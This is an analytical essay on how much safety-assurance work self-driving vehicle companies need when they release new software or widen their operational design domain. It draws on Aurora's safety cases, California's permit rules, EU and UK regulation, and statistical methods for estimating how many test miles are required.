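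Aurora's trucks went through a similar change with rain. Tomorrow's World Today reported that before Aurora had validated driverless operation in rain, its trucks monitored the weather between Dallas and Houston and pulled off the road in adverse conditions. After the validation, the trucks no longer had to stop for rain alone, so any safety-case claim that relied on their stopping for it needed revision.

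### The cost of every release

So far the software has stayed the same. When the company releases a new version for the same ODD, its existing evidence describes the previous version, so in principle it has to re-argue every driving claim for every part of the ODD.

Suppose a safety case has $d$ claims that depend on driving behaviour, and the company needs separate support for each of them in $S$ strata, such as a city at night or a freeway in rain. If it makes $R$ releases a year, and each one reopens a fraction $p$ of these claims, the number of claims it has to recheck each year is

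$$W = p \cdot R \cdot d \cdot S$$

With 40 driving claims, ten strata and a release every month, the company has to make 4,800 checks a year if every release reopens every claim in every stratum. With one stratum, it has to make 480. A company can therefore reduce the total by releasing less often as well as by limiting its ODD.

The total grows faster still if each release also adds a stratum. The company then checks one stratum at the first release, two at the second, and so on up to ten at the tenth, for a total of 55 stratum checks. With 40 claims per stratum, that makes 2,200 claim checks. If the evidence for old strata never expired, the company would need only 400.

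Many of these checks rerun simulations and need people only when something fails. It is harder to automate decisions about whether the simulations still represent the road, whether a failure matters and whether the argument still follows from the results. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, describe building and maintaining safety cases by hand as slow, resource-intensive and prone to inconsistencies, especially when the system changes quickly.

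The number of checks also depends heavily on the fraction $p$. If the engineers can show that a typical release affects only 5% of the driving claims, the company with ten strata has 240 checks a year, half as many as a company with one stratum that has to recheck everything.

### Reusing the argument

Incremental and modular safety cases are both meant to keep $p$ small. In an incremental case, engineers record which evidence supports which claim, and after a change they revisit only the claims it affects. Chen and colleagues build on the Assurance 2.0 method, which adds reusable pieces of argument and explicit counterarguments called defeaters. The developer must either answer each defeater or accept it as remaining risk. A clear-weather case might record the defeater "all braking tests took place on dry roads". This would be harmless until someone proposed adding snow, and engineers could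 then use it to find the evidence that needs replacing.

A modular safety case divides the system into parts and states what each part must do for the others. In the earlier snow example, the brakes need 46 m to stop the car from 30 mph on a slippery road. Suppose the perception module must detect a pedestrian at 60 m in light snow. That leaves 14 m, or about one second of travel, for the computer to react. If the company changes the brake pads, its engineers have to recheck the 46 m, but they don't have to redo the perception argument as long as the car still stops within that distance.

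A safety case can also have separate modules for the vehicle and the place where it operates. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle engineering and testing company, proposes one formal approval for the automated vehicle and another for each deployment, which assesses the vehicle's safety in that environment. A second city would need a new deployment approval, but much of the vehicle approval could carry over. How much work this saves depends on how many claims about the vehicle are true regardless of place. Claims about the power supply belong in the vehicle approval, but claims about pedestrian detection are harder to assign because detection depends on both the sensors and the street.

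Retraining a neural network can undo much of this. Suppose the company retrains its pedestrian detector with images of snow. Training adjusts parameters that the network also uses on clear days and at night, so its average accuracy could improve while it gets worse at recognising wheelchair users at dusk. The module boundary still helps, because the braking argument can stand as long as the detector meets its 60 m guarantee. But the company has to test the detector across the whole ODD to find out whether it does, so $p$ is close to one for the perception claims.

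An end-to-end driver, in which one network turns sensor data into driving decisions, may have no internal promise of this kind to check. Chen and colleagues, who include an engineer from Wayve, a British company that builds such drivers, present a case study of an end-to-end driver. They divide the safety argument into requirements, testing and service after deployment, and examine each stage under six headings borrowed from manufacturing, such as people, methods and environment. This structure can help engineers find the documents they need to revisit after retraining, but it does not limit where the car's behaviour may have changed.

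Developers can recover some of the old evidence. They can run both networks on the same recorded drives and study the cases where the outputs differ, although the recordings may not include the situations where the new network fails. Or they can keep the old network for clear weather and use the new one only in snow. This preserves the clear-weather evidence, but they need a new claim that the car switches between the two at the right moment.

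### How Aurora extended its safety case

Aurora has published enough about its driverless trucks to compare several extensions of their operating domain. In *The lifecycle of a Safety Case at Aurora*, Aurora (2022) explained that it keeps one general framework of claims and selects those that apply to a particular operation. A team must then produce the evidence for each claim. A board of senior leaders can approve the completed case, attach restrictions or postpone the operation.

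Aurora's safety case for testing with an operator at the wheel had about 200 claims. Removing the operator raised the number to almost 500 without adding any roads, and the case for driverless trucks that customers own and run had about 550. Aurora listed new vehicle platforms and new modes of operation as reasons to draw up a new case, but did not mention new routes or weather. If it handles those by adding evidence under existing claims, the number of claims will barely rise as the ODD widens, even when the work is substantial.

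Night driving shows that the time between releases can be a misleading measure of the work needed to widen a domain. Aurora began driverless service in April 2025 and validated night operation three months later, in July. But its trucks had been hauling freight at night with operators on board for years, covering more than 700,000 commercial miles since the start of 2023. Aurora also used public data to recreate in simulation several collisions between Dallas and Houston involving heavy trucks with human drivers, then varied details such as speed, distance and time of day to produce more tests. Three months therefore understates the effort, but counting from 2023 probably overstates it, because those trips also delivered paid freight and helped Aurora develop the system.

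Aurora reused less of its old evidence for the route from Fort Worth to El Paso, which opened in October 2025. The company had to validate the truck's response to dust storms. According to Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025), the truck slows down and, if the dust seriously impairs its perception, pulls over or leaves the highway. Aurora expected to use this capability again on the way to Phoenix, so some of the work for the El Paso route would also serve the next one.

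However, Aurora opened only the westbound direction in October and was still completing validation of the eastbound one. It did not explain the gap, though ramps, merges and signs differ by direction. The cities in Aurora's later total of ten routes form five pairs, which make ten routes if each direction counts separately. One pair, Fort Worth and Phoenix, combines two of the others, which meet at El Paso. The number of routes therefore grew faster than the length of new road.

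By February 2026, Aurora was arguing that most of the driving evidence would carry over to new routes. Its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) says that a new route requires driving skills and maps, and that the skills are now in place. The letter bases this on the "self-similarity" of American interstate highways. Aurora had just started supervised runs between Dallas and Laredo and aimed to validate driverless operation there within the same quarter. Its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) makes a similar case for complex, lower-speed settings, which need many of the skills its trucks already use on seven miles of surface streets in Houston.

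This is plausible for interstates, which follow common design standards. But Aurora was writing to shareholders, who want expansion to be cheap, and it did not publish the evidence it carried over. It also chose to run fewer driverless trucks while it validated routes, which suggests that validation still took resources that the service needed.

Spending is even harder to trace to a particular extension. Aurora's research and development spending, excluding stock-based pay, rose from $138 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $155 million in the fourth, while the company was preparing to add Phoenix and bad weather. It was also developing two new generations of hardware, so the increase doesn't measure what the wider ODD cost.

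Aurora also said in the February letter that it was adopting a new perception model that needed less computing power. By the reasoning above, a new model reopens the perception claims on every existing route, by day and night, in rain and in dust. Aurora has not said how many of its four million tests it repeated for the new model, or how much old evidence it kept. Those figures would help show how much of the assurance work came from changing the model and how much from adding new places.

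An outside review gives some support for the structure of Aurora's safety case. Edge Case, a safety engineering company, announced in June 2026 that it had spent three months comparing the safety case with UL 4600 and other standards, and had found it well structured, substantively aligned with industry best practice and actively maintained. Aurora hired Edge Case for the work, and Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, although Edge Case says he has no part in choosing projects or influencing reports.

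The reviewers examined the whole structure but only a sample of the claims, so their finding applies more to how Aurora organises its argument than to whether the evidence for rain or El Paso is sufficient. Aurora's first four driverless releases came roughly three months apart. If every release needed an outside review of the same length, reviewing would be continuous.

### Can indicators catch what the ODD leaves out?

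No one can show that an ODD description is complete, which is a serious objection to this approach. If the description omits a condition that matters, engineers will not know which claims to reopen when that condition appears. Defenders of the approach reply that safety performance indicators will reveal the omission once the vehicles are in service.

For example, one indicator in Loba and colleagues' truck case is the rate at which the truck fails to detect snowfall. If the rate passes a threshold, engineers look for the cause. They may find that they set the threshold badly, which Loba and colleagues expect to happen often in early commercial service. Otherwise, the engineers may have to restrict the ODD or change the sensors, and then revise that part of the argument.

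This works well against wrong assumptions about snow, because someone had already listed snow as a relevant condition, but less well against conditions that nobody listed. Suppose road salt dries on the sensor covers on clear days after a snowfall. The snow indicator would miss the problem, because no snow is falling. A general indicator, such as the rate of hard braking, might detect it, but averaging over all miles can make the change hard to see. If the cars normally brake hard once per 1,000 miles, and five times per 1,000 miles with salty covers, then having salty covers for 1% of miles raises the overall rate only to 1.04 per 1,000 miles. Engineers who looked separately at the days after snowfall would see the fivefold increase, but they would first need a reason to examine those days.

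Some indicators also need information that the vehicle can't supply. A truck that fails to notice heavy snow will record a trip in acceptable weather. To count these failures, the company has to compare its logs with weather station records or have people review the video. Near misses are useful because they happen more often than crashes and can give an earlier warning, but a car that never detected a pedestrian won't record how close it came.

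Rare failures can take a long time to appear. Aurora's trucks had driven about 250,000 miles without a human driver by January 2026, with no collisions that the company attributed to its system. If a gap in the ODD caused one crash every 500,000 miles on average, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none in 250,000 miles. A larger fleet would reveal the problem sooner, but it would also expose more people to it in the meantime.

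Indicators are therefore most useful for failures that are fairly common, have mild versions and show up in the data. They also add to the work of widening the ODD, because the company needs separate thresholds and data for snow, night and each city. After launch, the company will drive the fewest miles in the rarest conditions, which are also the ones for which it had the least evidence beforehand.

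## What regulators require before a service may expand

UL 4600 lets the developer and an assessor decide how much evidence is enough, but a regulator that issues permits has to set definite requirements. California requires test miles and documents when a company widens its ODD in certain ways. These rules are public and the same for every company, so they show how much work the law requires for a wider ODD. That may be much more or much less than the work needed to show that the wider service is safe.

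### California's seven changes

California's system has three phases: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which includes commercial service. The April 2026 rules require at least 50,000 test miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones in each testing phase (Mishra, Reuters, 2026). A new robotaxi company must therefore drive 100,000 miles before deployment, and CCJ puts the total for driverless trucks at a million. Some of the rules applied immediately and others phase in later, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

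Expansion has its own, lower price. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists seven changes that a company may not put into service until the department has approved an amended application:

1. Operating at a different level of automation, on the scale published by the engineering body SAE International.
2. Driving on a new type of road.
3. Raising the vehicle's maximum speed by more than 15 mph above the one on the permit.
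4. Driving in a new geographic area.
5. Removing a restriction, such as a ban on driving in heavy fog.
6. Adding a new make or model of vehicle.
7. Changing the days or hours of operation.

The older version that Justia reproduces had only the first five of the current seven items. Five of the seven (roads, speed, area, restrictions and hours) directly describe the breadth of the ODD.

The mileage depends on the kind of vehicle but not on the kind of change:

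| Vehicle | Miles at each testing phase, first application | Miles to amend a deployment permit |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Low-speed (up to 25 mph) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Heavy truck | 500,000 | 250,000 |

The documents are also the same for all seven changes. The company submits an updated description of its safety case, covering functional safety, SOTIF, AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. The company also identifies the new ODD, certifies that the vehicles cannot drive themselves outside it, and explains how they react if conditions change during a trip. It must also show that it has notified the local authorities, with a list of every public road it will use and the days and times of operation. The fee is $3,275.

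A company that first wants to test the wider ODD without a driver must also modify its driverless testing permit. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* applies essentially the same seven triggers at that stage. It requires 25,000 miles with a safety driver (250,000 for heavy trucks), a report of crashes, system failures and braking events, and a $70 fee. The wording appears to let a robotaxi company count the same supervised miles towards both applications.

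### A flat price for unequal changes

A robotaxi company must drive 25,000 miles before expanding its service, whether it is adding one hour in the evening or half the state. This is half the 50,000 miles a new company must drive at each phase, which amounts to assuming that about half of the old evidence carries over. That share may be too low for one more suburb with familiar streets, and it is surely too high for mountain roads in winter.

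For a large company, 25,000 miles is very little. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) reports more than 450,000 driverless trips a week across four states. If the average trip is four miles, which is a modest assumption, the service covers 25,000 miles in about two and a half hours. The supervised test miles take longer because test vehicles have to drive them in the new ODD, but ten cars each driving 100 miles a day would finish in 25 days.

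The miles must also cover the whole intended ODD, so a wider ODD leaves less evidence for each part. If a company divides its 25,000 miles equally among strata such as downtown at night or freeways in rain, it drives 12,500 miles in each of two strata but only 2,500 in each of ten. The rule sets no minimum for any stratum, so the company could drive 24,000 miles in the easiest conditions and 1,000 in all the others. The rule is stricter for a first heavy-truck application, which requires testing in all conditions in which the truck will operate, but it still sets no minimum for each condition.

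Some changes that affect safety do not exceed the threshold. Raising the top speed from 30 to 45 mph is an increase of exactly 15 mph, so the third item on the list does not apply. But the braking distance on a dry road would more than double, from about 13 m to 29 m. A careful developer would treat the higher speed as a substantial change to the safety case even if the permit did not need amending.

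The list also omits model size and release frequency, two of the other possible drivers of assurance work. A company can replace its neural network with one ten times larger, or release new software every week, without applying for an amendment, as long as none of the seven items changes. Under an earlier draft, companies would have had to submit a modified safety case within 10 business days of any material modification to its core elements. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department dropped this requirement after commenters objected that "material" was unclear and that reporting every change could be a burden. Companies now describe the safety case when they apply or when the department asks.

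This list may reflect what is easy to regulate as much as where the risk lies. Regulators can see a new city or road type from outside the company and write a rule about it. They would find it much harder to define which changes to a neural network matter. The list is therefore not good evidence that a wider operating domain takes more work to assure than software changes do.

The flat mileage requirement is only a minimum. The DMV can ask for more information, and it approves an application only if it is satisfied that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. Unlike the mileage, the safety case can also grow with the ODD. Its description may explain how testing covers "known unsafe and unknown unsafe scenarios" (Areas 2 and 3 of ISO 21448), and a company that adds snow to its ODD has more to explain about both.

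But the department normally sees only a description. It decided not to require all the supporting evidence, which it said could be highly technical and voluminous. It may, however, bring in outside experts to review the safety case. It also declined to prescribe a single standard. A short description could rest on a few weeks of work or several years, so the length of the file is also a poor measure of effort.

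### When miles from elsewhere count

California lets developers of heavy trucks drive most of their required test miles in other jurisdictions. Up to 400,000 of the 500,000 supervised miles required before driverless testing can come from elsewhere, as can up to 200,000 of the 250,000 required for a later modification. The company must have driven those miles in an operational design domain that is the "same" as the intended Californian one or "comparable" to it, and it must supply the crash, braking and system failure data that California would have required.

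The California DMV calls two ODDs the same when their testing conditions are identical, including road type, lane configuration, speed range, environment and traffic. It calls them comparable when they differ but are similar enough in key respects to show that the vehicle can operate safely in California. Those respects include how the road functions, limits on speed and lane use, climate, signs and lane markings.

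Few routes in two different states will meet the first definition. Interstate 10, for example, runs from Texas through Arizona to Los Angeles. California limits large trucks to 55 mph, while parts of the interstate in west Texas have an 80 mph limit, so the speed range is likely to differ even where the road looks much the same. A company like Aurora would probably have to argue that its Texas miles are comparable. That argument seems plausible for the desert stretch east of Los Angeles, but much less so for a snowy pass in the Sierra Nevada.

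The distinction affects how hard it is to get miles accepted, but every accepted mile counts in full, even one from a merely comparable road. Miles from a road that fails the test don't count. The DMV sets no numerical threshold and judges the company's evidence case by case. But similarity between places is a matter of degree, and it may vary with the claim being made. Texas miles could be good evidence that a truck keeps its lane in California but poor evidence that it recognises Californian roadworks.

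Light vehicles have no such allowance, so Waymo's driverless miles in Phoenix cannot count towards the mileage required for Sacramento, although Phoenix might be a better guide than foggy San Francisco to how the cars cope with a hot, flat inland city. A robotaxi company may still rely heavily on evidence from other states in its safety case.

### Waymo's larger map

It can be hard to tell from a permit when assurance work happens, as Waymo's most recent expansion in California shows. On November 21, 2025, the DMV approved a larger area, including San Diego and Sacramento, and a new vehicle, the Ojai, under the older rules. Waymo also needed the CPUC's approval to carry paying passengers in the new area. It applied on January 28, 2026, and the commission's staff granted approval on August 14 (Huneycutt, 2026, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*).

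Two earlier expansions went through the same steps much faster:

| Area added | DMV approval | Filed with CPUC | CPUC staff approval | Days from filing to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 11, 2024 | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 42 |
| San José and more of the Peninsula | March 17, 2025 | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 54 |
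| San Diego, Sacramento and other areas | November 21, 2025 | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | 198 |

(Waymo's own letter dates the 2025 approval to May 1, which would make that interval 36 days.)

The correspondence concerns passenger safety, not whether the cars could handle San Diego's streets, so the last column is not good evidence that wider expansions take longer to assure. In California, the DMV judges whether the vehicles can drive safely, and the CPUC reviews the passenger safety plan, which covers matters such as how riders find the right car and get help. In May 2026, the CPUC's staff asked Waymo for more about keeping unaccompanied children out of its cars and protecting riders during major disruptions. Waymo replied two weeks later, and a short period for protests ended on May 28. The approval came 78 days after that.

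San Diego's Metropolitan Transit System objected that stopped Waymo vehicles could block roads or trolley tracks, citing a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025. Huneycutt replied that safe operation on public roads was a matter for the DMV, which had approved the expansion before the outage. The objection therefore did not affect the CPUC's decision, even though it concerned the kind of local condition that a wider ODD brings in.

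The ODD that Waymo attached to its filing was already close to the widest that California's categories allow. It covered all speed limits, all hours, all rain and fog, and every type of road that a ride-hailing or delivery service can reach, including freeways and rural roads. The only weather it explicitly ruled out for driverless driving was widespread snow or ice on the road. Apart from the map, the wording had not changed since the DMV's approval in March 2025, and it applied to both the new vehicle and the old one.

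The approved scope grew only in area, but Waymo can operate in a smaller area than the one approved. The filing says it may also restrict some or all of its vehicles at certain times, around certain road features or in certain weather. The filing describes Waymo's technology as highly transferable, but also says the company completes "a thorough validation process" before driverless operation in any new area. Waymo decides how much validation is enough, and does not say how long it takes or what it costs.

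This makes the operated scope much more informative than the approved scope, but also much harder to observe. If Waymo stops its cars in heavy rain for a year and then lets them drive in it, the operated ODD has widened, and someone should have done the work that ISO 21448 describes. The permit would not change, because it allowed all rain from the start. A researcher who counted permit amendments would record one expansion, in November 2025, and miss every later time the service began operating in conditions that were already approved.

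The fixed mileage requirement may encourage companies to request a broad operational design domain (ODD). A company that must drive 25,000 miles for any amendment, and then wait for approval, has good reason to ask for everything it might want in the next few years. This isn't improper, and it spares the regulator a series of small applications, but it weakens the permit as a check on expansion. Under the new rules, a company must certify that its vehicles cannot operate outside the approved ODD. If that ODD includes nearly everything, the practical day-to-day limits are the company's own settings.

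### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, adopted in August 2022, governs approval of the driving system in fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer describes the operational design domain (ODD) and the safety concept. The approval authority then assesses both, audits how the company manages safety, and checks the vehicle in track and public-road tests. The regulation lists traffic scenarios, such as lane changes, crossings and motorway entries, and the manufacturer is expected to add others relevant to its ODD. Neither the EU nor the UK has based its system on a fixed mileage.

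The evidence required therefore grows more directly with the breadth of the operating domain than it does in California. A robotaxi that adds motorways must show that it can join one, which a shuttle confined to a business park need not do. The regulation doesn't set how many tests each scenario needs, so the growth in work still depends on what the authority will accept.

Member states keep control over how self-driving vehicles circulate and over local transport services, so EU approval doesn't give a company permission to operate everywhere. Under Germany's 2021 law, a federal authority approves the vehicle, and an authority under state law approves the area where it will operate. This resembles HORIBA MIRA's proposal for separate vehicle and deployment approvals.

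The test in the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally in particular locations and circumstances. Ministers must write the Act's safety principles with the aim of making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In principle, each new location or circumstance adds to what the developer has to show. But the Act leaves the amount of evidence to later rules and guidance, and the government plans to implement it fully in the second half of 2027. It is too early to say whether expanding to a second British city will take a developer a few weeks of extra work or a year.

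A separate part of the Act allows permits for automated passenger services, and each permit names the areas it covers. A service that resembles a taxi also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. San Diego's transit agency wanted a similar local say but did not get it. Under the British arrangement, some of the work grows with the number of authorities whose consent a company needs. Expanding into a neighbouring borough with identical streets could require a second consent, even though a single large authority could cover areas ranging from a dense centre to rural lanes.

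The EU regulation comes closest to specifying how safe the result should be. It suggests an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, aggregated over the service, though manufacturers may justify other measures. An aggregate limit can hide the risk in a new part of the ODD. Suppose a service has 0.8 deaths per 10 million hours in clear weather and then adds heavy rain, which accounts for 2% of its hours and carries ten times the risk. The new average is 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 8, or about 0.94, so the service still meets the limit even though its death rate in heavy rain is eight times that limit. An authority could prevent this by applying the limit to each part of the ODD separately, but the developer would then need enough driving in heavy rain to estimate the rate of a very rare event there.

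## Statistical theory: how much driving a wider claim needs

To apply a safety limit separately to heavy rain, an authority would need to know how many miles of driving in heavy rain are enough to show that deaths in those conditions are rare. A short formula gives a first estimate of the miles needed when driving is the only evidence, and its assumptions show what happens when the ODD widens.

### The zero-failure rule

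Suppose a car has the same small probability $r$ of causing a death in every mile, independently of all other miles. The chance that it drives $n$ miles without causing one is

$$(1-r)^n \approx e^{-rn}$$

An assessor who wants 95% confidence asks for enough miles that a car exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of getting through without a death. For a general confidence level $C$, this means setting $e^{-rn}$ equal to $1-C$, which gives

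$$n = \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{r}$$

This is the distance rule from Annex C of ISO 21448, with deaths in place of hazardous behaviour. At 95% confidence the numerator is almost exactly 3, so the car has to drive three times the average distance between deaths without one.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the rule to deaths on American roads. Human drivers had caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

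Even a very safe car can fail this test. A car with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a car ten times safer than people has a 74% chance. The company can choose in advance a test that allows one death, but that takes about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles for two harder questions, and repeated all three calculations for injuries and crashes, which are far more common:

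| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no worse than the human rate, with no events at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is better than the human rate, if it is really 20% better (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

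*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that calculations of this kind use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes a criterion for fleets that have had zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection matters for a young fleet that has had two or three deaths, but it matters less for the table, because the first row does not use the normal distribution and about 99 deaths would be expected over 11 billion miles.

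Taken literally, the formula makes the required mileage depend only on the confidence level and the rate, so the size of the model and the breadth of its use make no difference. If the confidence level and rate are the same, a network with ten billion parameters needs as many miles as one with ten million, and a service on a single loop of road needs as many as one that covers the country.

Both can still matter through the assumption of a constant rate, which requires the same car to meet the same mix of conditions throughout. New software changes the car, and a new city changes the mix of conditions. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test miles support a reliability claim only if the same version of the software drove them. Under that rule, a company with twelve releases a year would need 3.3 billion miles a year, however large its network was.

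The benchmark can change too. Kalra and Paddock used the national death rate because they were considering cars that could drive wherever a person can, and they note that more limited systems need a different benchmark. If people die half as often per mile on freeways as on roads in general, a company needs 550 million miles to show that its cars match human drivers on freeways. A narrow ODD of safer roads can therefore take more driving to assure than a wide one.

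### Proving each part separately

The simplest way to protect people in every part of an ODD is to require a separate proof for each stratum. If $K$ strata share the same benchmark, the required miles multiply by $K$, so ten cities need 2.75 billion miles.

The chance that a safe car fails also grows with the number of cities. A car ten times safer than human drivers has a 74% chance of passing one city's test, but over the 2.75 billion miles needed for ten cities it would still cause three deaths on average, so its chance of passing in all ten is 5%. If a company instead opens each city as soon as the car passes there, a car that is exactly at the limit in all ten cities has a 40% chance of passing in at least one by luck.

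Multiplying by $K$ assumes that the company can divide its miles equally among the strata. In ordinary service, the split depends on customers and the weather, and the rarest stratum takes longest. If a car meets a condition in 2% of its driving, it needs 275 million / 0.02 = 13.75 billion ordinary miles to collect 275 million in that condition. By then, the other strata will have far more evidence than required.

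Test drivers can reduce the mileage by seeking out the condition. If every test mile is in snow, the total falls back to 275 million, though few companies could drive that far in snow. Simulation that makes rare events common could reduce the total further if it is realistic enough. An assessor could also accept a looser limit for rare conditions. If the limit is five times the benchmark, the company needs 55 million miles in the condition, or 2.75 billion miles of ordinary driving.

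Deliberate testing is not always better than ordinary driving at finding faults. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compares the two for a system with a single fault. Suppose testers divide an ODD into 100 kinds of scenario and run the same number of tests on each, and the fault affects only one kind. That kind gets 1% of the tests, which is ten times its share of real driving if it makes up 0.1% of driving, but a tenth of its share if it makes up 10%. When a company has just added a rare condition, that condition makes up little of real driving, so deliberate tests of it should find faults faster than ordinary driving would.

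### Pooling the miles

The alternative is to count all miles together, in which case adding a city adds nothing to the requirement. The overall rate $\theta$ is the average of the rates $\theta_i$ in each stratum, weighted by the share $w_i$ of driving that takes place there:

$$\theta = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i$$

As with the EU's aggregate limit, the average can hide a serious danger. Suppose a car has half the benchmark death rate in 99% of its miles and twenty times the benchmark in the other 1%. Its overall rate is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.695 of the benchmark, so the service as a whole is safer than human drivers. But 29% of the deaths happen in that 1% of miles. Over 275 million total miles, the company would expect only 0.6 deaths in the dangerous 1% and would have a 55% chance of seeing none there.

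The pooled claim also depends on each condition's share of miles, which changes when the service expands. If the new cities raise the dangerous condition's share from 1% to 5%, the overall rate rises to 1.475 times the benchmark, even though the car drives exactly as before. The service stops being safer than people once that share exceeds about 2.6%.

Whether pooling is acceptable depends partly on what the safety claim is for. A regulator who wants fewer deaths in total may accept a pooled rate of 0.695, but a pedestrian who lives where the car is dangerous gets little benefit from its good record elsewhere. The choice of human benchmark also matters, as it did for snow. A car whose death rate in the dangerous condition is twenty times the human average is only twice as dangerous as human drivers there if their own rate in that condition is ten times the average.

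### Borrowing from the old cities

Most assessors would want something between these extremes, because ten good years in Phoenix are some evidence about Tucson. Statisticians call this compromise partial pooling and usually do it with a hierarchical model. The model gives each city its own crash rate and assumes that these rates scatter around a common average. It estimates the average and the spread from the earlier cities, then combines them with the new city's own record.

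In a common version, the old evidence acts like extra miles driven in the new city. If $\mu$ is the average number of crashes per million miles, $v$ is the standard deviation of the cities' rates divided by that average, and the new city has had $k$ crashes in $m$ million miles, the estimate of its rate is

$$\frac{1/v^2 + k}{1/(\mu v^2) + m}$$

Suppose a company's existing cities average one injury crash per million miles. If individual cities' rates typically differ from that average by 20%, then $v$ = 0.2 and the old evidence counts for as much as 25 million miles of driving in the new city. If they typically differ by 100%, it counts for as much as one million. Billions more miles in the old cities would hardly change either figure, because the average and spread of their rates are already known.

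If the new city has five crashes in its first million miles, the model's estimate depends on how much the old cities differ. When they are very similar, the model attributes most of the high count to chance and estimates 1.15 crashes per million miles. When they differ widely, it estimates three.

Partial pooling can greatly reduce the driving needed in a new city. If the limit is two crashes per million miles, a company with no earlier evidence needs 1.5 million crash-free miles to show with 95% confidence that it meets the limit. Evidence from earlier cities reduces this to half a million miles if their crash rates differ widely, and to zero if the rates are very similar. The method works less well for deaths, which are so rare that a company can't tell how much the death rate varies between its cities.

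It depends on the assumption that nothing known in advance makes the new city different from the old ones. A sixth dry, sunny city may satisfy this, but a snowy one does not, because the scatter among five dry cities contains no information about snow. The number of cities matters as well as the number of miles. Three cities are too few to measure the scatter well, however long the company drives in them. A company using this approach should need more driving in the early cities and less in later ones, as long as the cities are similar.

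### Starting from a belief about safety

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only miles driven, but every developer has some reason to think a car is safe before putting it on the road. Bayesian statistics can include that reason as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before testing starts. With no deaths in the data, however, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and few people could defend a complete prior.

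Strigini, Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only a partial belief, and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that a car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. The least favourable prior then assigns a 90% chance that the car is exactly 100 times safer and a 10% chance that it is just over the limit.

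The rest is a matter of odds. The assessor starts at 9 to 1 in favour of the car and wants to reach 19 to 1, which is 95%. Safe miles slowly raise the odds, because a car at the limit would be more likely to have caused a death by now. If $\theta$ is the initial confidence, $\varepsilon$ the death rate the developer aimed for and $p$ the limit, the distance is

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{C/(1-C)}{\theta/(1-\theta)}\right)$$

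This gives 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million miles, considerably more than their figure, and one who starts with 95% confidence needs none.

The result therefore depends heavily on the prior, and 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than people is a very strong belief before it has driven anywhere. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simple safety monitors, such as a system that brings the car to a stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods because they contain no machine learning. A developer whose car relied on one large network for everything would find such confidence harder to justify. The prior also limits what driving can show, since no number of safe miles supports a claim stricter than the rate the developer aimed for.

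### From City A to City B

The same method can apply evidence from one place to another. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles in City A without a death, which is enough to show that it is as safe as human drivers there. Before it moves to City B, the assessor states how confident they are that its death rate there will be no worse.

| Confidence that City B is no worse | Further miles in City B without a death |
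|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

A doubt of one percentage point adds 19 million miles to the driving required. At 80%, City B needs more than twice as much driving as City A did, even though the assessor thinks the car is probably just as safe there. This is because the 90% belief about the car applied only to City A, and the assessor has only the weaker belief that the car is no less safe in City B.

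At 80% confidence, the formula never requires fewer than about 160 million miles in City B, however good the record in City A. Past a certain point, more safe miles in City A even raise that requirement. A spotless record could also mean that City A is unusually easy, in which case it provides little reassurance about City B. The City A record can replace all driving in City B only if the assessor is at least about 96% confident that City B is no worse. So a company planning to expand may gain more from studying how the two cities differ than from driving another 100 million miles in City A.

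Zhao and colleagues use the same equation for a software update, with the old and new versions in place of the two cities. In this theory, a new city and a new release need the same amount of driving if the assessor is as confident that the city doesn't make the car more dangerous as that the release doesn't. The size of the network matters only if it affects that confidence.

This reasoning applies when the new conditions are probably no more dangerous than the old ones, which is not true of many ODD extensions. A company that adds snow to a clear-weather service can hardly claim to be 80% confident that snow is no more dangerous. If its confidence is 10% or lower, the worst case in the example above gives no assurance about snow, however far the car drives in it. The company would need a separate argument for snow, with its own prior.

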